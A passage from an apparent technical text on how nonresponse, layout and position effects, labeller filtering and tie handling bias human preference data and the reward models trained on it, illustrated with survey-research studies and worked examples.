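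Within a group, the method pairs up comparisons and trains the reward model to give the faster choice the larger reward gap. Let g_1 be the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the faster comparison, and g_2 the gap in the slower one. The model assigns this order the probability

e^(g_1) / (e^(g_1) + e^(g_2) + 1) × e^(g_2) / (e^(g_2) + 1)

If the gaps are 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the probability is 0.42. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.17, so the training penalty is higher. A comparison with no partner gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty.

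Grouping by labeller keeps a quick labeller's speed from being mistaken for strong preferences, and a developer could also group by layout. The method works only if faster choices indicate stronger preferences within each group. In simulations that assumed this link, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of responses, with four labels for each pair. The version that used real response times performed poorly. Another version ranked comparisons by how strongly the four labellers agreed, without any grouping. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 3.0 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's. Ranking by whether labellers had called their preference clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

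The researchers suspect that the recorded times were misleading because labellers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. If so, the task design distorted the covariate meant to measure preference strength. Agreement among the four labellers avoids that problem, but it depends on who they are. If all four come from the same group, a comparison that divides the population can look clear-cut.

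## When willingness to label and sensitivity to presentation are linked

Weights correct for who labels, and a layout term corrects for how the comparison looks. Applying them one at a time assumes that fixing one error leaves the other unchanged. That assumption fails if the people least likely to label are also unusually sensitive or insensitive to presentation.

### One cause, two errors

Suppose a project pays a fixed sum per comparison. Slow readers earn less per hour, so more of them leave. When two responses are shown one above the other, the slow readers who stay are more likely to judge the pair by the top response, because reading both takes them so long. Reading speed then affects both who labels and what they answer, which makes it what survey researchers call a common cause.

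Interest and time pressure could work the same way. Someone curious about AI may accept more invitations and read more carefully, while someone labelling between chores may skip many comparisons and skim the rest. Pay could have the opposite effect. People who depend on the income may complete the most comparisons but rush them, which would make the most willing labellers the most sensitive to layout.

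A person's true answer can also affect both whether they respond and how accurately they respond. *Assessing Survey Data Quality Making Use of Administrative Data* (Felderer, 2016) compared Germans' survey answers with official employment records. Income was related both to whether people skipped the income question and to how far their answers were from the truth. Similarly, a labeller who prefers a crude joke to a polite one may skip the comparison, or choose the polite joke because a supervisor might see the label.

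The effect of a common cause on the total error has an exact form. As before, let p be a person's response propensity, Y_b their benchmark answer and Y_d their answer in the layout that the project uses. Let D = Y_d − Y_b be the change that the layout makes to that person's answer. Then

E[pY_d] / E[p] − E[Y_b] = Cov(p, Y_b) / E[p] + E[D] + Cov(p, D) / E[p]

The first term on the right is the nonresponse bias from earlier, and E[D] is the average presentation effect in the whole population. The last term links the two errors and is zero if willingness to label is unrelated to sensitivity to layout. In that case, the average presentation effect is the same among labellers as in the population. Otherwise, correcting for who labels also changes the average presentation effect.

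Tourangeau's lecture *How Errors Cumulate* (2018) distinguishes errors that cancel, errors that add up and errors that are unrelated. One argument that they are unrelated is that taking part depends mostly on motivation, whereas mistakes depend mostly on memory and understanding. The reply is that the motives that lead someone to take part may also affect how hard they try. Tourangeau lists nine hypotheses about the link between taking part and making mistakes, including interest in the topic and general cooperativeness, but suggests there may be too many theories relative to findings.

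### Surveys that could check the answers

To measure both errors, a researcher needs records of the true answer for everyone in the sample, including the people who never respond. Nonresponse bias is the difference between the respondents' records and those of the whole sample. Measurement bias is the difference between respondents' answers and their own records. No such records exist for preferences, so the evidence comes from surveys about facts that records can verify.

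Tourangeau, Groves and Redline (2010), in *Sensitive Topics and Reluctant Respondents*, surveyed people registered to vote in Maryland. Official records showed that 43.7% of the sample had voted in 2006. Among the people who responded, 57.0% had voted, but 76.0% said they had. Nonresponse bias therefore raised the turnout estimate by 13.3 points, and measurement bias raised it by another 19.0 points. Nonvoters were less likely to respond than voters (26% against 41%). If no voters denied having voted, about 44% of the nonvoters who responded falsely claimed to have voted.

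The researchers also sent $5 to a randomly chosen half of the sample, which raised the response rate from 23% to 44%. The table uses the figures in Tourangeau's lecture.

| | Voted (whole sample) | Voted (respondents) | Said they voted | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 43.4% | 54.8% | 75.9% | 11.4 | 21.1 |
| No payment | 44.0% | 61.0% | 76.0% | 17.0 | 15.0 |

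The payment brought in more nonvoters, so the respondents resembled the sample more closely. But the estimate was no better, because measurement bias grew by about as much as nonresponse bias fell. A researcher who saw only the answers, 75.9% and 76.0%, might have concluded that the reluctant people were like the willing ones.

Part of the increase in measurement bias comes from having more nonvoters among the respondents. If the paid nonvoters had made false claims at the same rate as the unpaid ones, the bias would have been about 17.4 points instead of 21.1. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. *Beyond Response Rates*, a dissertation that tested a $5 payment in a mail survey of registered voters, found the same pattern on three voting questions, though mostly without statistical significance. But the payment also made people more willing to admit to highly undesirable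 attitudes and behaviour, so it does not seem to make answers less honest in general.

Records are also available for the survey of University of Maryland graduates that Olson and Kennedy (2006) analysed in *Examination of the Relationship between Nonresponse and Measurement Error*. The university had records on all 4,726 eligible people in the sample, 1,559 of whom responded. In the table, nonresponse includes people who broke off the interview or skipped the question.

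| | Whole sample (records) | People who answered (records) | Their answers | Nonresponse bias | Measurement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a D or an F | 62.1% | 60.7% | 45.5% | −1.4 | −15.2 |
| Received a W (withdrew from a course) | 69.6% | 68.1% | 47.9% | −1.5 | −20.2 |
| Graduated with honours | 9.8% | 12.3% | 17.2% | +2.5 | +4.9 |
| Alumni association member | 9.3% | 15.9% | 23.2% | +6.6 | +7.3 |
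| Donated to the university | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.4% | +11.2 | +0.8 |

The link can be strong for one question and almost absent for another in the same survey. Among graduates surveyed about their time at university and since, poor grades had little effect on whether people took part, but at least a quarter of the respondents who had received a D or an F denied it. Donors were much more likely to respond than other graduates (41% against 28%), yet the reported share of donors was nearly right. Only for membership of the alumni association did nonresponse and misreporting both produce large errors in the same direction.

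Olson and Kennedy found no sign that reluctant graduates answered worse. On the question about withdrawing from a course, the error was about 20 points for people who responded after one or two calls and for those who needed ten or more. They also fitted 216 models to test whether people with a low response propensity were more likely to break off, skip questions or give wrong answers. Only 15 were significant at the 10% level, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance. The test on people who first refused and later agreed is much weaker, because there were only 73 of them.

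Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010), in *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, used the same survey to study survey mode. Everyone started on the telephone with an interviewer, and some then had to switch to a website or an automated telephone system. Answering without an interviewer can make people more honest, but many dropped out at the switch, and for some questions this loss offset the gain in accuracy. Measurement error tended to be the larger problem for embarrassing facts, and nonresponse for flattering or neutral ones. Sakshaug and colleagues found less evidence that people who were harder to recruit gave less accurate answers, but they used the same graduates as Olson and Kennedy, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence on this point.

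Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Nonresponse and measurement error in employment research*. Their German study combined answers from PASS, a household panel survey, with records of contact attempts and official employment data to examine how nonresponse bias and measurement bias changed as interviewers made more effort to recruit people. According to IAB, the employment research institute behind the project, people who were harder to contact or less likely to respond gave less accurate answers. The quality checks that needed no outside records did not show this difference.

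This matters for preference data, where developers have only internal checks, typically counts of skipped questions and "don't know" answers. These checks can miss a reluctant labeller who answers every comparison but is still influenced by the layout.

### Did reluctant respondents answer worse?

Part of the conflict comes from how researchers define "reluctant". *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* (Olson, Feng and Witt, 2008) reviewed 44 articles, including seven that checked answers for accuracy. When researchers measured reluctance by the number of follow-up attempts, later respondents were less accurate in almost every comparison. When they looked at people who had refused and then agreed, only one of 14 comparisons was statistically significant, and these respondents were more accurate about as often as they were less accurate.

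Someone who needs six reminders may be busy, and may hurry through the questions for the same reason. A person who refuses at first may instead object to something specific, such as a lack of privacy, and answer carefully once an interviewer has dealt with it. This is speculation, but it suggests that a labelling project should record refusals and reminders separately. The number of reminders is still an imperfect guide to how carefully someone will answer, since the Maryland graduates who needed many calls were no less accurate.

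The review found no consistent pattern for questions about attitudes, which are closer to preference labels than questions about hospital visits or voting. The published evidence may also overstate the link. Articles that reported skipped answers for individual questions tended to select those on which reluctant respondents did worse, while studies of whole questionnaires found smaller differences or none. Olson and colleagues conclude that the connection between the two errors depends on the question.

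In the Maryland voter survey, the link arose because failing to vote made people less likely to respond and gave them a reason to misreport, not because they were generally unwilling to cooperate. Preference data may show the same pattern on comparisons with a socially approved answer, such as those about charity or prejudice, but not on comparisons of code. A developer should therefore test for the link separately for each kind of prompt.

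### When weighting makes the error larger

Suppose a population has two equal groups, and all labellers see the stacked layout. Group 1 supplies 80% of the labellers and group 2 supplies 20%. In the benchmark layout, 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 would prefer response A, so A's true share is 55%. The stacked layout lowers A's share by 2 points in group 1 and 15 points in group 2, perhaps because more people in group 2 read slowly.

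| | Share of population | Share of labellers | Prefer A in benchmark layout | Prefer A in stacked layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 58% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% |

The raw labels give A a share of 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 35 = 53.4%, which is only 1.6 points too low. Weighting the groups to match the population corrects the mix of people, but it lowers A's share to 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 35 = 46.5%, which is 8.5 points too low, so the labels now favour the wrong response.

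Weighting makes the error in A's share larger, moving it from −1.6 to −8.5 points, because it removes two positive terms that partly offset the presentation effect. Selection adds 3 points, because group 1 likes A more. The link between willingness to label and sensitivity to presentation adds another 3.9. Few labellers belong to the sensitive group, so the average presentation effect is only −4.6 points among labellers, compared with −8.5 in the population. The total error before weighting is therefore 3 − 8.5 + 3.9 = −1.6 points.

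Weighting makes the estimate worse here partly because selection and presentation shift it in opposite directions, but weighting can make it worse even when they don't. The next table uses different tastes and sensitivity for the groups but keeps the true share at 55%.

| Group 1: true share and shift | Group 2: true share and shift | Raw labels | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, −2 | 50%, −15 | 53.4% | 46.5% |
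| 50%, −2 | 60%, −15 | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| 50%, −15 | 60%, −2 | 39.6% | 46.5% |

In the second row, selection lowers A's share by 3 points, and the layout lowers it by 4.6 points among labellers. Weighting still increases the error slightly, because it gives more influence to the group that the layout affects most. In the third row, the people who label most are the most sensitive to the layout, as they might be if they rush to earn more. Weighting then reduces both errors. A developer who knows only the labels and the population shares can't tell which row applies.

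The developer needs to estimate the presentation effect separately for each group. If the developer randomly assigned layouts and averaged the effect over all labellers, the estimate would be −4.6 points. Adding 4.6 points to the weighted figure would give 51.1%, which is 3.9 points too low. Adding 2 points to group 1's share and 15 to group 2's instead restores 60% and 50%, and weighting those gives the correct 55%.

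Estimating the presentation effect separately for each group requires more data from the small group. With 1,000 labellers split evenly between two layouts, only 100 people from group 2 would see each layout. For a single comparison, the standard error of that group's presentation effect would be about 7 percentage points. The developer could recruit extra people from group 2 or average over many similar comparisons.

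It is simpler to show everyone the benchmark layout. The raw labels would then give 58%, and weighting would correct that to 55%.

Like ordinary weighting, these corrections fail if the people in a group who label differ from those who don't. If the slowest readers in group 2 never label, the experiment will understate how much the layout would affect the whole group.

### Removing inconsistent labellers

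Developers sometimes try to reduce measurement error by dropping labellers who seem inconsistent. If consistency is related to people's opinions, this creates selection bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent labellers tended to give lower harm ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100. When they split labellers at the median of a measure of inconsistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. Across all labellers, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

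Dropping the less consistent half of labellers would raise the average rating by roughly 6.6 points, half the gap between the two halves. Their summary instead reports the full gap, over 13 points, as the effect of filtering. For instance, if the more consistent half averaged 70 and the other half 57, filtering would raise the overall average from 63.5 to 70.

The researchers also report that removing inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. To reach these verdicts, they repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. In their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of labellers voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If there were about 150 prompts, the 18.6% would fit the sum of these counts, and removing only the less consistent half would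 flip about 11%. Removing half the labellers at random would be a useful comparison, since verdicts near the threshold can change by chance.

The flips don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Suppose again that the halves average 70 and 57. If the less consistent labellers would also average 70 when reading carefully, their errors lower the overall average and the filter corrects it. If they really find the prompts less harmful, 63.5 is the right average for the whole pool and the filter adds an error of 6.5 points. The ratings are compatible with both explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

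The measure of inconsistency makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. It doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a labeller's ratings within a theme / expected variance for random sets of that labeller's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme is a poor predictor of how the labeller will rate it. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts in the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a labeller who notices the difference will rate them differently.

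Suppose two people each rate 20 prompts about weapons and 20 about personal finance, and both would give exactly the same ratings if asked again. The first gives every weapons prompt 100 and every finance prompt 0. Her ratings don't vary within either theme, so her ratio is 0. The second gives 100 only to the ten worst weapons prompts and 0 to everything else. The variance of his ratings is 2,500 within the weapons theme and about 1,875 in random sets, a ratio of 1.33. His ratio for finance is 0, so he averages 0.67. The filter would drop him and keep her, raising the average rating from 37.5 to 50, although both are reliable and he just has a higher threshold for calling something harmful. Differences in threshold could therefore produce a negative correlation without any unstable answers, though this example doesn't prove that they explain the correlation of −0.65.

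### What labeller traits could not predict

Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear predictor of inconsistency among the 97 PluriHarms labellers in their analysis. They tested gender, ethnicity, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. They can't rule out small effects, but they conclude that simple screening wouldn't identify inconsistent labellers in advance. The result also gives little reason to expect demographic weights to repair the filtered pool.

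A demographic check can therefore miss the bias the filter introduces. If men and women, or liberals and conservatives, are about equally inconsistent, the filter removes similar shares of each, so the pool's demographic make-up and the demographic weights barely change. But the average harm rating still rises by 6.6 points, because the filter removes the more lenient people within every group.

The weak predictions don't rule out a common cause either, because the traits in the model don't directly measure whether someone was in a hurry or had a high threshold for harm. The average harm rating is strongly related to inconsistency, but it is an outcome rather than a background trait, so a developer can't know it before labelling begins.

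In the model for PluriHarms, inconsistency also depended more on the theme than on the labeller. Theme accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency that the traits did not explain, while stable differences between labellers accounted for about 11%. The rest was noise or was specific to particular combinations of labeller and theme. Dropping a labeller from the whole dataset therefore discards their ratings on themes where they were consistent, and keeps other labellers' ratings on themes where almost everyone was inconsistent.

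Before dropping any flagged labellers, a developer could ask a random sample of them for a slow second reading, which helps to tell taste from error. The test should include some unflagged labellers, because a second reading may change their ratings too.

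## When the presentation decides who answers

Randomly assigning labellers to layouts makes the groups similar at the start, but some layouts make people skip comparisons or quit. If different kinds of people skip or quit under each layout, a developer who compares only the completed answers is comparing different kinds of people as well as different layouts.

Suppose half of all labellers are patient and 80% of them prefer response A, while only 40% of the impatient half do. Nobody's choice depends on the layout. When the responses appear side by side, everyone answers and A gets 60%. The stacked layout requires scrolling, so half of the impatient labellers leave. Out of every 100 people, 50 patient and 25 impatient ones remain, and 40 + 10 = 50 of those 75 choose A, or 67%. The stacked layout seems to make people prefer A more, but A's share is 7 points higher only because some impatient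 labellers left.

A causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows where the 7 points come from:

layout → answers the comparison ← patience → prefers A

Random assignment makes layout unrelated to patience among everyone who received a layout. But both affect whether a person answers. Once the analyst drops the people who didn't answer, patient labellers are more common in the stacked group, so layout and patience become related. This is collider bias, as in the earlier example about internet use. If the layout also changes people's choices, the graph needs another arrow from "layout" to "prefers A", and the gap between layouts in the completed answers reflects both that effect and the difference in who answered.

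Economists who study job training have the same difficulty. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, asked whether Job Corps, a US programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. An evaluation had assigned applicants at random, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Lee's method, now called Lee bounds, gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

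### Trimming the layout with more answers

Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to one of two layouts. In layout 1, 95% of people answer, and 60% of those who answer choose A. In layout 2, 80% answer, and 70% of those who answer choose A.

| Per 100 people assigned | Answer | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| Layout 2 | 80 | 56 | 24 |

The naive effect of layout 2 is 70 − 60 = +10 points. To get a better estimate, the developer assumes that everyone who answers in layout 2 would also answer in layout 1. Lee calls this monotonicity because switching from layout 1 to layout 2 can change people only from answering to not answering. Under this assumption, the 80 people who answer in layout 2 would answer in either layout, and 70% of them choose A in layout 2.

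The 95 answers in layout 1 come from 80 people of the same kind and 15 who would have left layout 2. The developer can't tell which 15, but can work out the two extremes:

- If all 15 chose A, removing them leaves 42 votes for A out of 80, or 52.5%. The effect of layout 2 is 70 − 52.5 = +17.5 points.
- If all 15 chose B, removing them leaves 57 votes for A out of 80, or 71.25%. The effect is 70 − 71.25 = −1.25 points.

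For people who would answer in both layouts, the effect therefore lies between about −1 and +18 points, the narrowest range that the data and the assumption allow. Collecting more labels wouldn't narrow this range, but using a layout that fewer people leave would. If 92% answered in layout 2 and 70% of them still chose A, the developer would trim only 3 answers and the range would be +8 to +11 points.

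In the Job Corps data, Lee found an effect on wages of between 4.2% and 4.3% at week 90, although about 54% of people had no recorded wage. The interval was that narrow only because nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs then.

Recorded traits can also narrow the range. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how to trim within groups of similar people. Suppose that in layout 1, 20 of the 95 answers come from beginners, 8 for A and 12 for B, and that only 5 beginners answer in layout 2. All 15 extra answers must be from beginners, so at most 8 of them can be for A and at most 12 for B. The range shrinks to between +2.5 and about +9 points. When people choose between two responses, though, grouping helps only if some group has fewer votes for A or for B than the number to trim from it. If the 15 were spread thinly over large groups, the range would still be −1 to +18.

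*Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the method to more than two presentations, such as several text sizes. It again applies to the people who would answer whichever version they received. The assumption becomes that anyone who would answer when shown one particular version, such as the smallest text, would answer when shown any of the others.

### Results for everyone

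Lee's range leaves out the 15 people in 100 who answer only in layout 1 and the 5 who answer in neither. A developer who wants the effect for everyone can use worst-case bounds, which fill in the missing answers to make the result as low as possible, then as high as possible. If everyone had answered, A's share would be between 57% and 62% in layout 1 and between 56% and 76% in layout 2. The effect is therefore between −6 and +19 points.

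This calculation needs no assumption about who leaves, and its range is only about 6 points wider than Lee's. Wages are much harder to bound, because a missing wage could be very low or very high. Four years after assignment, worst-case bounds put Job Corps' effect on wages between −75% and +80%, while Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%.

A has a majority in both layouts even under the worst-case assumptions about how the missing people would have chosen. The developer can therefore be confident, allowing for chance, that more people prefer A, despite not knowing whether layout 2 helps or hurts it.

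### If some people answer only in layout 2

Monotonicity fails if some people would answer in layout 2 but not in layout 1. Suppose layout 1 is side by side and layout 2 is stacked. Most people who leave may do so because they dislike scrolling through the stacked layout, but someone who enlarges the text may be unable to read two narrow columns. We can't rule this out from the labels, because nobody sees both layouts.

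Without the assumption, the developer knows only that at least 95 + 80 − 100 = 75 people in 100 would answer in both layouts. In the worst case, 20 answers in layout 1 and 5 in layout 2 come from people who would answer only in that layout. Trimming that many answers from each group puts A's share between 49% and 76% in layout 1 and between 68% and 75% in layout 2, so the effect is between −8 and +25 points. Lee notes that this approach works only if the two response rates add up to more than 100%. It could suit people who have already accepted a labelling task, but not everyone invited, since most of them may never reply.

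Equal response rates don't prove that the groups are comparable. If 90% answer in each layout, monotonicity implies that the same people would answer in both. That assumption would fail if layout 1 lost beginners while layout 2 lost experts. Lee suggests comparing the background traits of the people who answered in each group. A clear difference would count against the assumption, but the check can't detect differences in traits that nobody recorded.

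Even a small violation can make Lee's bounds exclude the true effect. In an example constructed in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023), the treatment had no effect and only 2.5% of people broke the rule, but Lee's bounds ran from 0.02 to 1.46. Okamoto's alternative lets the analyst state how many people might break the rule. Allowing up to 5% of those who would respond without the treatment to break it gave a range of −0.04 to 1.53, which includes zero.

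### How strong would the hidden link have to be?

Sensitivity analysis means varying an assumption to see when the conclusion changes. Suppose 75% of the people who answered in layout 2 had chosen A, instead of 70%. Lee's bounds would then be about +4 to +23 points, and layout 2 would seem to help A. With Okamoto's method, the lower limit reaches zero if only 95% of the people who answer in layout 2 would also answer in layout 1. The developer can ask whether as many as 1 in 20 of them might not answer in layout 1, which is easier to discuss than whether monotonicity holds.

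Okamoto's method assumes that those 1 in 20 have the same preferences as the other people who answer in layout 2. This could be false if they leave layout 1 because it makes an offensive response more prominent.

The same approach works for the link between leaving and preference. In the original figures, if the few people who leave layout 1 are like those who stay, A's true share there is 60%. If layout 2 has no effect on the population's overall share, 60 people in 100 must prefer A in that layout too. Since 56 of them answered, only 4 of the 20 people who left can prefer A, and the other 16 must prefer B. People who prefer B would therefore have to be six times as likely to leave as people who prefer A (40% compared with about 7%).

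A factor of six would be surprising if the responses were two polite emails, but less so if response A contained something that people who prefer B find upsetting. Analysts often compare the link to leaving that an unrecorded trait would need with the strongest such link they can measure. If under-35s were twice as likely to leave as older people, the unrecorded trait would need a much stronger link to leaving than age has. This is only mildly reassuring when the recorded traits are demographic, because demographic traits often predict preferences poorly.

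### Labels that the developer removed

Developers create the same kind of gap when they exclude judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study in which people compared personalised and ordinary responses to their own ChatGPT queries, collected 972 judgements, not counting repeats. The researchers removed 151 because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The remaining 821 consisted of 673 preferences and 148 ties.

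If the 151 excluded judgements could have had any outcome, any share calculated for the full set has a range of 151/972 = 15.5 percentage points. For instance, ties make up 18% of the remaining judgements, but they could make up anything from 148/972 = 15% to 299/972 = 31% of the full set.

The study also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the language model to use personal information. The table adds a sensitivity analysis to the study's results, under the assumptions that the researchers removed the same share of judgements under each instruction and that every excluded person would have chosen a side.

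| Instruction to the model | Preferred personalised | Preferred ordinary | Excluded judgements needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 40.6% | 57% for ordinary |
| Normal | 38.7% | 41.9% | 59% for personalised |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 49.3% | 90% for personalised |

With the normal instruction, ordinary responses would lose their lead if the excluded judgements leaned modestly towards personalisation. With the aggressive instruction, nine in ten of the excluded judgements would have to favour personalisation, compared with only 41% of the remaining preferences. The exclusions therefore probably would not overturn the finding that people dislike aggressive personalisation, but they could overturn the small leads in the other two rows.

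The researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by reporting the results with the excluded labels added back, since they have most of them. That would show how much the filter changes the results, but not what an inattentive person would have preferred after reading properly. If a response pair was incomplete, there may be no preference to recover.

Filtering can also turn a presentation effect into selection. If more people fail attention checks in a stacked layout, removing them leaves different kinds of people in the two layouts, just as if they had quit. A developer should therefore count removals separately for each layout and can apply the same bounds to them.

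### Ties, no preference and "cannot judge"

A labeller may finish a comparison without choosing A or B because they found the responses equally good, noticed differences but didn't care about them, or couldn't judge. These reasons have different consequences for a reward model, but a single "skip" or "tie" button records them all the same way.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same" as the middle of a five-point scale and recorded it as a tie. The scale had no option for labellers who couldn't judge, so some of the 148 ties may have come from people who didn't understand the responses.

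An interface for comparing AI-generated videos makes finer distinctions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TasteRoute*, let people choose video A, video B, "no preference" or "cannot judge". Anyone who couldn't judge then had to say why. Each of the four available reasons calls for a different response from the developer:

| Reason for not judging | What it implies | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
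| Playback problem | The person didn't see the comparison properly | Treat as missing, and show it again |
| Both videos unacceptable | The person judged both and found them bad | Record as a judgement of quality |
| Difference not meaningful | The videos seemed nearly equivalent | Consider treating as a tie |
| Unclear prompt | The person didn't know what to judge against | Rewrite or remove the prompt |

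"Difference not meaningful" overlaps with "no preference", so two people with the same opinion could choose different options. The interface offered these options only in four introductory comparisons for each of nine annotators. For the main dataset, the annotators rated each video's quality separately and then ranked the videos, with ties allowed.

How the developer treats such answers changes the learned reward. Suppose 50 people choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose neither. If the 20 answers are real ties, a common approach is to count each as half a win for each side, as Tam and colleagues did. A then has 60% and the reward gap is 0.41. If the 20 people had playback problems unrelated to their preferences, the developer should leave their answers out. A then has 50 of 80 votes, or 62.5%, and the gap is 0.51.

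Tam and colleagues also dropped pairs of videos for which no single outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) was the most common, which left 7,062 of the 8,181 pairs. The dropped pairs probably included many good videos, because two annotators who each had a preference agreed only 57% to 62% of the time when neither video had a flaw, compared with 83% to 85% when at least one of the annotators had rejected a video. Removing contested pairs therefore removes evidence that people's tastes differ.

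### Honest uncertainty or a shortcut

Survey researchers have argued for years about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Eckman and colleagues explain that some see it as an easy way to avoid thinking, while others regard having no opinion as a valid answer and think that forcing a choice makes the data worse. For preference labels, forcing a choice records preferences for people who have none, but offering "don't know" may lose weak preferences that people could have expressed with a little more effort.

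Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving labeling through social science insights*, tested a "don't know" option in the earlier experiment on hate speech and offensive language. According to the conference slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), 1,007 people recruited through Prolific each labelled 20 tweets. The researchers asked the questions in three ways, each with and without the option. Fewer than 3% of labellers who had the option chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

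Eckman and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the option doesn't encourage shortcuts. The result suggests people won't use the button constantly in a short task. But 20 tweets may be too few for boredom to set in, and someone comparing long chatbot responses could avoid more reading by pressing it. The stable distribution is weak evidence, because if under 3% of answers are "don't know" and the option doesn't affect the others, no category's share can change by more than 3 points.

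Eckman and colleagues also cite a study in which labellers identified relationships described in texts and could mark their answers as uncertain. The labellers did so more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model performed worse on the same kinds. This is better evidence of honest uncertainty, since people looking for a shortcut would have less reason to single out the texts that were hard for the model.

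The experiment on tweets also gave people a more obvious way to take shortcuts. One version asked about offensive language first, and people who said a tweet was not offensive skipped the question about hate speech. Another asked about hate speech first, and people who said a tweet was hate speech skipped the question about offensive language. Kern and colleagues report that 39.3% of tweets received a hate speech label in the first of these versions and 46.6% in the second. In each version, the answer that ended the task sooner was more common than it was in the other version, as one would expect if some people wanted to avoid the extra question. But the order of the questions differed too, so the results don't prove that people took shortcuts.

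The *TasteRoute* interface has a similar imbalance. People who choose a video are asked two follow-up questions, one about their reasons and one about the strength of their preference. Those who answer "no preference" are asked only about their reasons, and those who answer "cannot judge" are asked only why. The difference hardly matters over four comparisons, but over several hundred it could tempt people to choose the neutral answers to avoid the extra question. Giving every answer the same number of follow-up questions would remove that incentive.

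A developer could test for hidden preferences by randomly giving half of the labellers a "no preference" button. Suppose 10% of that half use it, and 62% of the others choose A. In the half without the button, 64% choose A. If the button doesn't affect anyone else's answer, the people who used it would have chosen A at a rate of

(0.64 − 0.9 × 0.62) / 0.1 = 0.82

A figure of 82% would mean many of them had a leaning they didn't express. A figure near 50% could mean they had no preference, or that they had real preferences that happened to split evenly. As with the separate benchmark sample, dividing by a small share magnifies errors. If 10% use the button, an error of 1 point in the 64% becomes 10 points in the result, and if only 3% use it, 33 points.

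## What the two errors do to a reward model

Selection bias and presentation effects matter to a developer because they change the gaps between scores that a reward model learns. A few invented numbers are enough to illustrate how each error does this.

### Position and the learned gap

Let g be the advantage a response gains from appearing on the left (the constant c in the earlier position formula). We add g to A's lead when A is on the left and subtract it when A is on the right. The same term describes home advantage in sport. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* points out that it also suits taste tests, where people may prefer whatever they try first.

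Suppose a developer compares a new system with an old one and always puts the new system's responses on the left. If the true gap is 1 and g is 0.5, labellers choose the new system s(1.5) = 82% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.5. With the new system always on the right, it learns 0.5, so the error equals g in both cases. If the old system were better by 0.3, the new one would still come out 0.2 ahead when placed on the left. Since the reward model's input doesn't include each response's position, the model may attribute the extra votes to a feature of the new system's writing, such as opening with a summary, and then reward that feature in other responses.

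The next training step magnifies the error. Developers usually penalise the language model for drifting away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by e^(gap/λ). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) builds on this standard result. With λ = 0.5, the true gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, while the gap of 1.5 multiplies them by 20 and the gap of 0.5 by 2.7.

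Showing each order half the time removes most of this error. A then wins 82% of comparisons on the left and 62% on the right, which averages to 72% and gives a learned gap of 0.94. The gap shrinks because the logistic curve flattens towards 100%. Without the position effect A would win 73%, so being on the left adds 9 points but being on the right subtracts 11. The shrinkage is small here, but with g = 2 the learned gap would be only 0.45. The better response still gets the higher learned reward however large g is, because s(r + g) and s(r − g) average more than one half whenever the true gap r is positive.

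That protection depends on both responses gaining equally from the left side. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) proposes a model for chess in which the order effect can be larger for stronger players. The effect could also vary between responses, for instance if a striking opening sways only people who read it first. Suppose B is better by 0.2, but A gains 1 from being on the left and B gains nothing. A wins 69% on the left and 45% on the right, or 57% overall, and the reward model learns to score A 0.28 above B.

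Real datasets can leave the source of a position difference unclear. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, labellers favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives two possible reasons, that stronger systems may have written more of the second responses or that labellers may favour what they read last. If the pairs were otherwise evenly matched, the imbalance would amount to a bonus of ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.13 for the second position. Separate helpfulness ratings also favour the second response (39.3% against 33.9%), but they are a poor check because labellers gave them in the same task, just before choosing. A developer who knew which system wrote each response could compare the same system's results in both positions.

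### A mix of labellers

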